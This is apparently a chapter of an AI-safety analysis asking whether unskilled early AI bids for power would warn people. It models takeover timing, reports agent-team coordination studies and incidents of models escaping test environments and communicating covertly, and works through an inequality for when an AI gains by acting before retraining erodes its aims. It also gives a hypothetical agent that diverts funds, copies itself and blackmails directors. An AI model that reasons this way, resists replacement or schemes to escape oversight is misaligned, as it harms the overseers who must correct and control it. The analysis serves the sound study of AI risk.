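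Their model has a headquarters and two local managers. Let *λ* be the factor by which a manager's effort becomes more valuable when headquarters coordinates both branches. Let *α* be the value of her effort when she works alone, as a share of its value when she works with headquarters on one branch. If local knowledge can move, central ownership is sure to produce more value when *λ* > 1 + 3*α*. For a manager with an *α* of one fifth, this condition requires coordination to make her effort more than 60% more valuable. If the knowledge cannot move, local ownership does better in the model.

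This model describes efficient firms, and an AI seeking power would not have to be efficient. But the model suggests that companies would have commercial reasons to gather scattered know-how into central AI systems, even if no AI schemed to obtain it. Lee's rocket companies and defence contractors might refuse to share what they know with a rogue AI and still put it all into an AI system they trust.

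### Learning to choose experiments

A guide based on transcripts depends on experts having already done the work. An AI might also develop judgement by trying things and seeing what happens. A good test case is deciding which experiment to run next, a skill scientists often learn by working beside better scientists.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this in *TasteVal* on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Each attempt could use one AI chip for up to 40 hours. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent. The standard for each task was the best human attempt.

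Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same score. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, against $9,123 for a human expert. A prediction in 2024 that AI would lack this kind of judgement for decades would have been wrong within two years.

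The models were still using fairly conventional methods. None of the 540 submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that wasn't already in the literature. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring how fast they got there, had also been doubling only about every 15 months.

For political skill, the more important limit is the feedback. Scoring a submission typically took less than ten minutes, and the score had little random error. Jaffe and Sherburn made four of the tasks messier by hiding the scoring method, and the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54. With only four tasks, the drop was not statistically significant, and the human experts had been able to see their scores, which put the model at a disadvantage in the comparison. But even the messier tasks gave better feedback than politicians get.

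### Practice that has to wait for the calendar

Jaffe and Sherburn also explain that a longer run allows more rounds of learning from results, while a bigger computer cluster only allows more experiments in each round. Likewise, more copies of an AI learning about power would allow more experiments in each round, but not more rounds.

Suppose, for illustration, that a skill takes 1,000 cases to master and that each copy can handle five supplier negotiations a day. Suppose also that the world has 50 national elections and four attempted coups a year, and that copies somehow observe all of them.

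| Kind of practice | Cases a year, 100 copies | Cases a year, 10,000 copies | Time for 10,000 copies to reach 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier negotiations | 182,500 | 18.25 million | Less than a day |
| National elections | 50 | 50 | 20 years |
| Attempted coups | 4 | 4 | 250 years |

Adding copies lets an AI learn from many more negotiations, but it doesn't increase the number of elections or coups. Two hundred copies could study each election and get a fuller picture of why people voted as they did, but they would all see the same result. Suppose chance contributes a variance of *s*² to each election, and each copy's own observation errors contribute *o*². After *m* elections with *n* copies watching each one, the variance of their combined estimate is *s*²/*m* + *o*²/(*mn*). Extra copies shrink only the second term. If both sources of error are the same size, even infinitely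 many copies would only halve the variance left by one copy per election.

Negotiations have a smaller version of the same problem. Ten thousand copies that negotiate on the same afternoon will all use the approach they started with. If the developer retrains the model every week, the copies get 52 chances a year to improve their approach, however many negotiations they complete.

Still, 20 years is probably much too long for elections. No campaign manager has worked on 1,000 national elections, and most people who lead a coup have never led one before. Human experts manage with very few cases, and an AI with the same data efficiency could too. If it observed every national election for one year, it might see more of them than most political consultants do in a career.

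Big political events also include many small ones that happen every day, such as candidates asking donors for money and party officials bargaining over who gets which seat. Copies could practise these in parallel, and practise related skills in company boardrooms or local councils. History books cover much of the rest.

The collective part of the legislator example, when each legislator is waiting to see what the others will do, seems hardest to practise this way. An AI could therefore become very good at persuading one legislator long before it could tell when to call the vote. If the loop works at all, a reasonable guess is that skills practised in parallel would take months to learn, and skills that depend on major political events would take years. An AI seeking power through business would face a shorter delay than one planning a coup, because more of what it needed to learn would come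 up in an ordinary working week.

### What would slow the loop down

Much of the most useful experience may never enter a training set. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to privacy law, rules on where companies may store data, and limits on what they may use it for. Political bargaining often leaves no record. AI agents that a minister's staff use for everything else might learn that a wavering legislator was promised a job, but only second-hand and without hearing the tone of voice.

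Even with a complete record, someone has to work out why things turned out as they did. A party may win an election because of its message, or because the economy recovered in time. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models handled a much simpler version of this problem worse than people. The strongest human researchers measured how much results varied by chance in their first experiment, then ignored any later improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance.

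Sharing makes this weakness worse, because it spreads bad lessons as quickly as good ones. If one campaign manager wrongly concludes that attack advertisements won the election, her rivals may draw other conclusions, and some of them will be right. If a developer trains the same wrong conclusion into a model, every copy has it. These are correlated errors, mistakes that many AI systems share because they are copies of one model or had similar training.

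The people an AI deals with learn too. Suppose that copies of a negotiating agent discover that a false deadline usually gets a better price. Buyers will start to notice, and a buyer who learns to ignore one copy's deadlines can ignore every copy's. The copies can adapt in turn, so the advantage goes to whichever side adapts faster. Copies retrained weekly would adapt faster than most purchasing departments, but more slowly than an experienced politician, who can change her approach in the middle of a conversation.

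### When copies work together

Patel predicts that copies exchanging their internal representations directly would almost never misunderstand each other. Today's AI agents mostly exchange messages and files, and they coordinated badly in several experiments from late 2026.

Having the same information can make agents coordinate worse. In experiments reported in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose between services that could complete up to eight of their requests. Groups from five different models left some of this capacity unused. They wasted less when each agent in a group got a different random number than when all nine got the same one. For two of the models, agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both cases, but they spread out less well when they shared a number. Copies that have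 all learned the same lesson from the same memory could easily fail to spread out too.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied teams of agents that each worked for a different user but had to share something, such as a computing budget or a clinic's calendar. It compared these teams with a single agent that served all the users, across 77 scenarios in four environments. In the computing task, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible value, against 64% for the single agent. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

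The clinic is the most relevant case for shared learning, because the agents often had the knowledge they needed. In some scenarios, a patient's details arrived over several phone calls. In 80% of the cases where the Opus 5 team failed to get such a patient an urgent appointment in time, some agent had every relevant fact by the end. In 57%, the agent handling the patient had them all when it last acted. Passing knowledge to every copy would not have helped the patients in that 57%, because the agent handling them already had the facts and still did not book the appointment.

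Different users' agents may be a poor model of copies plotting together, since the copies could share one goal. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of agents that did share one. One agent acted as project manager and eight as programmers, all running on the same model. They built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to balance catching nearly every case against keeping costs down, and could not fully achieve both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's software than for software built by a single agent.

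Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the job, were less likely to test whether the whole system was safe, and more often ignored or explained away problems they found. More capable models did not reliably do better. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on one task and the smallest on another.

These results are about safety and service to users, so they are only indirect evidence about a bid for power. A plot by many copies would probably suffer if each copy did its part and none checked whether the whole plan worked. But simple remedies helped in both studies. Srinivasan and colleagues brought teams back to the single agent's standard by putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down what safety required. In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told every agent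 to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from any caller and make the booking before ending the call. Opus 5 teams then succeeded 95% of the time, up from about 70%, and did better than the single agent. Copies trying to gain power could also appoint a leader and write clear instructions, so poor coordination is unlikely to hold them back for long once they or their developers notice it.

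## The view that unskilled early attempts would warn people

Even if copies and experience close the know-how gap within some number of years, the gap could help people in the meantime by making the first attempts to gain power fail in public while better ones are still years off. An AI that wanted power would have to judge for itself when it was ready. All AI systems might wait until they have the skill, but some may judge badly and act too soon.

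### The most overconfident system goes first

In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) argues that the least sensible AI system may act first and alert people to the others, so it matters too, although people who worry about AI takeover usually think about the most capable one. The principle is named after a player in a well-known video of an online game, who charges at a group of monsters while his team is still planning and gets everyone killed.

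A scheming AI would have to predict how people around the world would respond to its attempt to gain power, and it could not test its plans much without risking exposure. It also could not wait forever, since people might discover it or shut it down, or an AI with different goals might move first. titotal sees no reason to expect every AI to handle these problems well. An AI could be superhuman at mathematics and still be as bad at geopolitics as a rather dim person, just as Isaac Newton was a great physicist who spent a lot of his time on alchemy.

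In titotal's simplest model, 1,000 AI systems are secretly preparing to take over. Each needs 10 years of preparation to have, say, an 80% chance of winning. None knows how long it needs, so each guesses, and the guesses are normally distributed with a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 2 years. The average guess is right, but the date of the first attempt depends only on the lowest guess.

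Any one system has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of guessing less than 3.5 years, so it would not be surprising if one of 1,000 systems did. The lowest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations below the mean, so the first attempt is expected at 10 − 2 × 3.24, or about 3.5 years. When titotal ran the model many times, the most common result was about 3.8 years. The average is a little lower because some runs contain an exceptionally rash system.

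With fewer systems, the lowest guess is less extreme. The first attempt comes at 6.9 years on average with ten systems and at 8.3 years with three. titotal says that with three systems, the first attempt has a decent chance of being on time and an equal chance of being four or more years early. An exact calculation gives about a one in eight chance of being on time and a one in fifteen chance of being that early, so the warning is less dependable than titotal suggests if very few systems are scheming. titotal doubts there would be so few, especially if successive versions of a company's model count separately.

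Developers also release systems one after another, so titotal built another version of the model in which new systems appear over five years. As the systems improve, the preparation they actually need falls from 10 years to 1, and the standard deviation of their guesses about it falls from 3 years to 1. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attempt came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. The early systems guessed least accurately and also started first.

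titotal did find settings that produce no warning. Suppose releases are spread over 50 years, the preparation needed falls from 100 years to 1, and the standard deviation falls from 10 years to a tenth of a year. A system from the first year expects to need about a century, so even if it is 30 years too optimistic, it will not move until year 70. A system released in year 50 needs only one more year and knows it, so the first attempt is a competent one. When titotal lowered the initial requirement from 100 years to 70, the first attempt was premature again. A know-how gap therefore has to be the right size to produce a warning. It must be large enough for early attempts to fail, but small enough for a rash system to think it can succeed anyway.

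Missing know-how could make an AI worse at guessing whether its plan will work. The British physicists who tried to build a laser from papers did not know what they lacked, because the papers did not mention it. An AI that has read everything about coups may not notice that its plan depends on something nobody wrote down, and so overrate the plan. But many books describe amateurs botching coups, and an AI could learn from them to allow for problems it cannot identify.

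An AI system could even correct for titotal's argument by waiting longer than it thinks it needs to. Bidders at an auction face a similar problem, called the winner's curse: the person who most overestimates the prize's value tends to win it and overpay. Sensible bidders therefore offer less than their own estimate. If all 1,000 systems added 6.5 years to their guesses, the average first attempt would be on time. But a single system that didn't add the delay could still act too early and warn people about the rest, and a system that prepares for 16 years when it thinks it needs 10 gives people much longer to find it. titotal accepts that some AI systems might wait until they were almost certain of winning, but doubts that all of them would.

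### When the systems are near-copies

All of this relies on many independent guesses, which advanced AI may not provide. Most organisations will find it cheaper to rent copies of a leading model than to build their own. Rivals that do build their own have good reason to copy a method that has already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. If developers then use the first model to help build later ones, its faults may carry over to them.

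AIs that are built alike may still reach different judgements. Developers adapt copies of a model to different jobs, and a copy that works in a defence ministry sees different information from one that books hotel rooms. Humans are also built much alike, and they disagree about when to launch a coup. Still, 1,000 copies of one model would probably give far fewer than 1,000 independent guesses, because their errors are correlated.

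titotal's post does not model shared errors, but adding them takes only one more step. Let *r* be the correlation between any two systems' errors. Each system's guess is then

10 + 2 × (√*r* × *C* + √(1 − *r*) × *Z*)

where *C* is an error that all the systems share, *Z* is an error of the system's own, and both are standard normal. The shared error moves every guess by the same amount and averages out to zero, so only the individual part makes one system hastier than the others. For 1,000 systems, the expected date of the first attempt becomes 10 − 2 × 3.24 × √(1 − *r*).

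| Number of systems | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.9 | *r* = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.3 years | 8.8 years | 9.5 years | 9.8 years |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 7.8 years | 9.0 years | 9.7 years |
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | 5.4 years | 7.9 years | 9.4 years |

At a correlation of 0.9, the first of 1,000 systems to act does so after about 8 years on average, which is about 2 years early instead of 6.5. The chance that even this system prepares for the full ten years rises from almost zero to about 14%.

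Outcomes vary widely around these averages because the systems now share much of their error. Suppose the shared error makes every system overestimate its strength and act four years too soon. With a correlation of 0.9, the guesses cluster around 6 years, the first attempt comes at about 4, and practically all the other systems intend to follow before year 10. Nobody could miss that many failures. But 1,000 systems acting badly at once might do far more harm than one, and people have to survive an event for it to count as a warning shot. If the shared error instead makes every system underestimate its strength, they all over-prepare and people get no warning.

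Systems that can talk to each other might also compare their guesses, or stop rash systems from acting. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models inside the company had communicated through an unauthorised message board, so it is not safe to assume that even current systems act independently. titotal doubts that a conspiracy of AI systems would last, since sensible members could not be sure that the others were sensible, and any member might gain a lot by betraying the rest. People might also detect the conspiracy. These objections are more convincing for AI systems from many developers than for copies of one model.

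### Acting on poor odds

An AI might also act early without being overconfident. If it knows its chances are poor but expects them to get worse, trying now may still be its best option.

Developers often retrain and replace their models, which is one reason to expect unskilled early attempts. *preparing for a warning shot*, an early 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a model may expect to lose its current goals before it is capable of a takeover. It might then make a clumsy or partial attempt, such as seizing control of a laboratory to give itself more computing power.

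A simple inequality shows when that would make sense. Let *p* be the AI's chance of success if it acts now, *P* its chance if it waits until it has more skill, and *s* the probability that it lasts until then with its aims intact. Suppose success is worth 1 to it, and that failure and replacement are both worth nothing. Acting now is worth *p*, and waiting is worth *s* × *P*, so it should act now only if

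*s* < *p* / *P*

If an AI's chance of success is 5% now and would be 60% later, it should act now only if its aims have less than about an 8% chance of lasting until then. The chance of lasting shrinks quickly over several replacements. If the AI has to wait through four new versions, that chance drops below 8% once each version has less than about a 54% chance of keeping the AI's aims. An AI that puts the chance at 50% for each replacement should therefore act now.

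Whether an AI should act now or wait also depends on how fast it expects to learn. If waiting would raise its chance of success from 5% to just 10%, it should wait only if it has at least a 50% chance of lasting that long. An AI that already has some chance of success therefore has more reason to try early if its know-how gap is closing slowly.

The same post mentions an exception, in which a model is confident it can pass its aims on to later models and may prefer to do that instead of gambling on an attempt. A model would also have less reason to gamble if its successor were a near-copy. If developers train each version in much the same way, the next one may have roughly the same aims without the current one doing anything, so the current one would lose little by being replaced.

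The inequality also assumes that the AI gets nothing out of cooperating. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, lists what a fuller comparison would include:

- how much the AI values its best option that does not involve a takeover;
- how much it values the world it would actually get by taking over, which might be badly damaged or shared with other AI systems;
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing;
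- how likely it thinks it is to succeed;
- how much it dislikes the result of a failed attempt.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments for expecting AI takeover could skip most of this because they were about an AI that could win easily and in many ways. In one old example, an AI that wants to make a single paperclip takes over the world to check again and again that the paperclip exists. The plan would look much less attractive if it had even a 1% chance of getting the AI shut down and its paperclip destroyed. An AI that lacks political skill faces far worse odds, so its other options matter a great deal.

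Suppose cooperation is worth *c* to the AI, on the scale where success is worth 1, perhaps because people will keep doing some of what it wants even after they replace it. Waiting is now worth *s* × *P* + (1 − *s*) × *c*. If cooperation is worth nothing, an AI with a 5% chance of lasting should act now. Otherwise, acting now is still worth 0.05, but waiting is worth 0.03 + 0.95*c*. Waiting is better once *c* is above about 0.02, which means a tolerable outcome only about 2% as good as success is enough to stop the early attempt.

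That would do almost nothing to stop the same AI if it survived and its chance of success reached 60%, because cooperation would then have to be worth more than 0.6. The threshold is lower if the AI strongly dislikes failure. If failing is as bad for it as succeeding is good, the attempt is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and cooperation only has to be worth slightly more. Even so, it takes much less to prevent a desperate attempt than a capable one.

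This is a problem for anyone counting on early failures to warn people, because making cooperation slightly more attractive could prevent those failures while leaving the AI just as willing to seek power once it is ready. The change would still give people time they could use well. Carlsmith hopes that weaker AI systems will help with alignment research and computer security before much stronger ones arrive, which they can do only if they cooperate.

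Some AI systems might never need to attempt anything illegal. In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett argues that an AI could campaign for the right to own its labour, sell its services, and buy an enormous number of paperclips. This would avoid a war in which people and other AI systems would fight back. Barnett takes this as a reason to worry less about takeover, and it does make violence seem a poor choice for a cautious AI. But if an AI gained wealth and influence legally, there would be no failed coup to warn people.

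### Smaller bids by weaker systems

In his earlier report on power-seeking, Carlsmith expects the first warning signs to be much more modest than a failed attempt to take over the world: lying to people, breaking out of a contained environment, or getting into computers without permission. Weaker systems are more likely to misbehave in situations where people will catch them, and the sooner researchers see this behaviour, the longer they have to work on the cause.

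titotal makes a similar point about ambition. Robbing Fort Knox or seizing control of a billion-dollar company is extremely hard, but much easier than conquering the world, so AI should become capable of it sooner. More people would want to use AI for such things, too. titotal expects the neighbours of the first small country to fall to an AI-assisted attack to take notice, if only to protect themselves.

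Uneven abilities make partial failures more likely. *preparing for a warning shot* notes that AI systems can be extremely good at some tasks and very weak at others, so one may overestimate itself or misunderstand an important constraint. For example, an AI might be good enough at hacking to take over a company's servers but not know how to persuade the staff to leave them running. It would get far enough to alarm people and then fail. The post does not claim that a dramatic warning is likely, only that early writing on AI safety was too quick to rule one out.

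An older version of the argument is about lying. The LessWrong page *Treacherous Turn* quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who wrote in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, because a web of lies soon becomes complicated. People sometimes call his scenario the "sordid stumble", in which the AI gives away its bad values before it has learned to hide them. Keeping up a deception takes a lot of social know-how, so an AI that lacks it should be more likely to stumble. But training could also gradually teach an AI to mislead people. If developers reward a system whenever users rate its answers as honest, it may get better at sounding honest without ever telling an obvious lie.

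Carlsmith's report gives another reason to expect few unskilled attempts. Understanding what power would bring may be very similar to understanding what would get an AI caught. If so, AI systems might learn both at about the same time, and the period in which they seek power openly and badly could be short or never happen. The need for tacit knowledge could make that period longer. An AI can learn from books why money and allies are useful, but it may need practice to tell when a particular official has become suspicious.

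Carlsmith expects warnings to become rarer as systems improve, even if nobody has corrected the systems' aims. A more capable system can better predict which attempts to gain power people will detect. Developers may also train away the bad behavior they see without correcting the aims behind it. For example, a system that they punish for lying may learn only to avoid the lies they can detect. If early failures are followed by a quiet period, that could therefore mean either that the problem is solved or that the systems have become more careful.

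People also have to interpret what they see. In July 2026, an agent running on OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward as saying that the agent had cheated on its task and had not gone rogue. An AI can evidently cause a visible security failure without wanting power for its own sake, so a warning does not have to come from a schemer deciding to move, which is the case titotal considers.

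### What coups suggest

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists 457 coup attempts, of which 227 succeeded and 230 failed. It defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to remove the sitting leader. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days, so the 1991 Soviet plot that removed Mikhail Gorbachev for three days counts as a failure.

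So even people with inside knowledge, and often with soldiers under their command, failed about half the time. An AI that knew politics only from text would presumably do worse. But the failures do not prove that the plotters were overconfident, because plotters who correctly judged their chances to be 50% and accepted those odds would also fail half the time. If all plotters waited for the 80% chance that titotal's systems aim for, and judged it correctly, only a fifth of coups would fail. Human plotters must therefore be overestimating their chances, accepting odds below 80%, or both.

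The success rate also shows that a badly prepared attempt can still work. titotal expects a great many warning shots if most AI systems turn out to be malevolent. A few early failures would be very useful to people, but a long series of attempts would be dangerous because one of them might succeed. If each premature attempt had only a 5% chance of working, independently of the others, twenty attempts would have a 64% chance of producing at least one success.

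Open coup attempts are visible. In a note dated 29 August 2026, Powell and Thyne added an attempt in Niger from that day to their online list, with the outcome to follow within a week. A coup must eventually become public because the plotters need other people to obey them. An AI that wanted to govern would have the same problem, but one that only wanted money or a hidden copy of itself would not.

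Plots that never reach this stage are much harder to count. Powell and Thyne leave out plots and rumours, partly because large news organisations often miss them and partly because governments invent them as an excuse for repression. When they checked earlier lists of coups, they rejected 167 entries because nobody had openly tried to seize power, and another 171 because they found no evidence that anything had happened.

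The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, does include conspiracies. It lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. The failure rate is 46% without the conspiracies and 59% if they count as failures. Even this list can contain only conspiracies that somebody found out about. A group of officers who met twice and gave up because they decided the air force would not support them would probably not appear on any list.

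Those officers are the best judges of their own chances, so their absence from the record is a serious gap. Suppose that for every open attempt in Powell and Thyne's data, plotters quietly dropped one other plan. Visible failures would then make up about 25% of all plans, compared with 50% of open attempts. Nobody knows how many plans were dropped, and the number could be much higher. An AI that considered a bid for power, decided it lacked the skill and carried on with its normal work would be just as hard to detect, unless its developers could read the reasoning behind that decision.

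## The view that no useful warning would come

Some people expect an AI that wants power to be careful enough never to make an early attempt, like the officers who met twice and gave up their plot without alerting anyone. Others expect early attempts but doubt that people would do much about them. Both groups conclude that nobody should count on a useful warning, but the first needs evidence about how an AI judges its own chances, while the second needs evidence about how people respond to shocks.

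### Waiting until it can win

The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the careful strategy the "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Like the deceptively aligned systems described earlier, the AI cooperates while it is weak and turns on people only when it is strong enough to win. Bostrom thought early accidents could make people less careful. For example, if driverless cars crash less often as their software improves, people may conclude that smarter systems are safer in general.

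In *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, a 2020 post, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger expected the first advanced systems to be very alike, so if they were deceptive, they could coordinate and all wait for the best moment. A critic replied in the comments that this would require a sudden jump in ability, from barely deceiving anyone to carrying out a joint betrayal, with nothing in between.

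Another reader answered that there could be no warning even without a jump in an AI's skills, if those skills arrive in a certain order. The reader distinguished skill at taking power, skill at deception, and skill at knowing whether one could take power now. Even if all three improve gradually, an AI that gets good at deception and at judging its chances before it gets good at taking power will probably succeed on its first attempt, because it won't try until it is likely to win. The reader compared this to a mutiny. The plotters keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side, so the captain may get no warning even though the crew's anger has grown slowly for months.

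| What the AI is bad at | What it would probably do | What people would see |
|---|---|---|
| Only taking power | Wait and behave well | Nothing, until a capable attempt |
| Taking power and deceiving people | Try to wait, but give itself away | An AI with bad aims, perhaps before its release |
| Taking power and judging its chances | Act too soon, or wait longer than it needs to | Possibly a failed attempt |
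| Only judging its chances | Act when it can already win, or wait longer than it needs to | No failed attempt |

An AI that tries to take power expecting to win, and fails, must have two weaknesses at once. A lack of practical know-how is one of them by definition, because it makes the AI bad at taking power. It produces a warning only if it also makes the AI worse at deception or at judging its own chances.

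### Which skills the gap would damage

An AI that waits to seek power needs little skill at deception. It mainly has to keep doing the work its developers trained it to do, much as a cashier who plans to rob the till next year can be a good cashier until then. A lack of know-how matters more if the AI prepares while it waits, because it might have to hide money, explain odd requests or keep two allies from sharing what they know.

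An AI's ability to judge its own chances probably depends more on tacit knowledge, since it can't rehearse much without exposing itself. But it can decide to wait without an accurate estimate. A chess beginner knows she would lose to the world champion, even if she doesn't know whether she would win one game in a thousand or one in a million. As long as the know-how gap is wide, even an AI that judges its chances poorly may realise it isn't ready.

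The hard decisions come later, when the AI is good at many related things and must guess whether the skills it still lacks will matter. If most misjudgements happen at that stage, the first failure will come shortly before the gap closes and leave people little time to respond. titotal's model of overconfident systems assumes something closer to the opposite, that the earliest systems make the largest errors. Nobody has good evidence either way, so it is unclear how useful a warning would be.

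The critic's best reply to Hubinger was that we should look for small deceptions rather than a failed takeover. People often deceive one another for small gains, long before they have the power to take over the world. An AI might likewise trick a chief executive into handing over the company's money and then spend it on something else. The other reader objected that the company would then shut the AI down, so an AI with bigger plans would hold back, but granted that this might not deter an AI with a short-term goal, which it could achieve before the shutdown.

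This seems right, and it limits the treacherous turn argument to patient systems with distant aims. Some AI systems may be neither patient nor ambitious. Later in the exchange, the critic guessed a 60% chance of AI deliberately doing something bad enough to be huge news, such as blowing up a building, but only a 20% chance of a failed attempt to take over the world. Both guesses assume that AI improves gradually, and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems can do that much damage.

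### Learning the wrong lesson

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to halt the development of more capable AI, accept that there may be shocks along the way but doubt that these would help much. In *Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy mistake that lets people stop it at the last second. Any disaster that people survive would therefore almost certainly come from a much weaker AI, and people might learn only about the dangers of weak AI.

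Suppose a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had to trick the model into helping, the companies might say that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

If an agent's bid for power fails because it badly misread the people around it, an obvious but mistaken repair is to train it to read people better. Customers would like the improvement, but it would also narrow the gap in know-how that made the bid fail.

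Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers understand AI well enough to learn from a failure. When a fire killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause, worn wiring near a leaky coolant pipe, and worked out why it had spread so quickly. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding a specific fault that caused it. This contrast is slightly overstated, because developers can examine some of what goes on inside a model. Still, they could discover that an AI had tried and failed to gain power, and never find out why it tried.

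People may also stop paying attention to small signs that keep recurring. In *The Lemoine Effect*, on the same website, Yudkowsky and Soares name this problem after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for saying that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. They think the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI first, before the technology justifies it. Others correctly dismiss the alarm, then find it hard to take the same concern seriously when the technology has improved. Science fiction had long treated a machine's claim to have feelings as a momentous event, but when real models produced such claims, developers mostly trained them to give non-committal answers.

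The Lemoine effect is a plausible guess drawn from a few cases, but repeated incidents can also persuade people. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that AI systems are dangerous in a certain way, and then hears of ten incidents, each 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real. If the incidents are independent, the odds should rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, which raises the probability to about 75%. Ten incidents with a shared cause should count for less. Someone who judges each incident separately, finds it too weak to matter and forgets it will stay at 5%. Yudkowsky and Soares are in effect predicting that most people will do this. Their prediction is about habits and institutions, which could turn out differently for AI.

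### A failed bid at an electricity company

A shock has to do several things before people take effective action. A made-up case shows how a clumsy bid for power might fare.

Suppose an AI agent handles purchasing for a regional electricity company. One weekend it diverts £40,000 to rent servers for a copy of itself. It then writes to two directors, threatening to publish their expense claims unless they give it control of the equipment that switches power lines on and off. It has misjudged both directors, who telephone each other instead of giving in. By Monday morning the company has shut the agent down and found the copy, and no customers have lost power.

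| Criterion | What it requires | How the failed bid does |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event actually happens | Uncertain, because the agent has to misjudge its chances or have little to lose |
| Timely | People still have time to respond | Probably passes, although another developer's system may be more skilled |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression | Probably fails, with no blackout and no victims |
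| Sudden | It happens quickly enough to be a shared moment | Passes |
| Unexpected | It surprises people enough to change their minds | Uncertain, since films have shown worse for decades |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Passes if the company publishes its records, and otherwise uncertain |
| Causes backlash | People turn against further AI development, instead of wanting more of it | Uncertain, since the directors may feel that ordinary caution worked |
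| Response ready | Somebody has a workable policy and the standing to promote it | Depends on what people did beforehand |

The agent's lack of skill makes the warning come earlier but also makes it less striking. A citywide blackout would be far more striking, but an agent that could cause one would also be closer to succeeding. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction*, a LessWrong post, argues that catching a model plainly trying to escape would be an adequate warning, because it would show both impressive technical ability and clearly bad aims. The purchasing agent shows bad aims but not much ability, so a sceptic could admit that it wanted power and still not take it seriously.

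Attribution also means establishing both what the agent did and why. The records might leave no doubt that the agent wrote the threats, but people could still disagree about whether it wanted power, copied a story from its training data or followed instructions that a hacker had hidden in an invoice. Each explanation suggests a different remedy.

An event can make up for doing badly on one criterion by doing very well on another, so treating all eight as strict requirements would be too pessimistic. The Soviet satellite Sputnik hurt nobody when it was launched in 1957, but *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* points out that by 1959 the annual budget of the US National Science Foundation was three times its level before the launch. Sputnik is less reassuring about backlash, though, because Americans responded by trying to catch up. If the agent at the electricity company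 came from a rival country, a government might well respond by building a better one.

### What earlier shocks changed

Soares regards the COVID-19 pandemic as a trial run for AI. In early 2021 he urged people in the effective altruism movement to do all they could to improve governments' policies on biological risks. He thought that if governments could not agree to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them, they would not handle the much harder case of AI. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022, posted as So8res), he reported that the effort had achieved roughly nothing. A ban should have been fairly easy, because few researchers do this work and no large industry depends on it. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote in August 2025 that the research was still largely unrestricted worldwide, although the US government seemed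 inclined to stop funding it.

The pandemic is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody has established whether a laboratory leak caused it, so it shows how people respond when they can't agree on who is to blame. In *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed if a lab causes a major disaster* (2022), the LessWrong writer lc argues that people see a pandemic as a natural event, whereas an AI disaster would give politicians and journalists a company to punish. Commenting on Soares's post, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that COVID-19 is just one example, and that a government can be bad at one task and good at a harder one. He suggested this might leave about a 10% hope of a sane response to AI.

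lc prefers the comparison with nuclear power. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 did not conclusively kill anyone, but in lc's account it let campaigners win rules that made new American reactors uneconomic. That gives the accident too much credit, as American utilities had been cancelling reactor orders since the mid-1970s, when costs were rising and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected.

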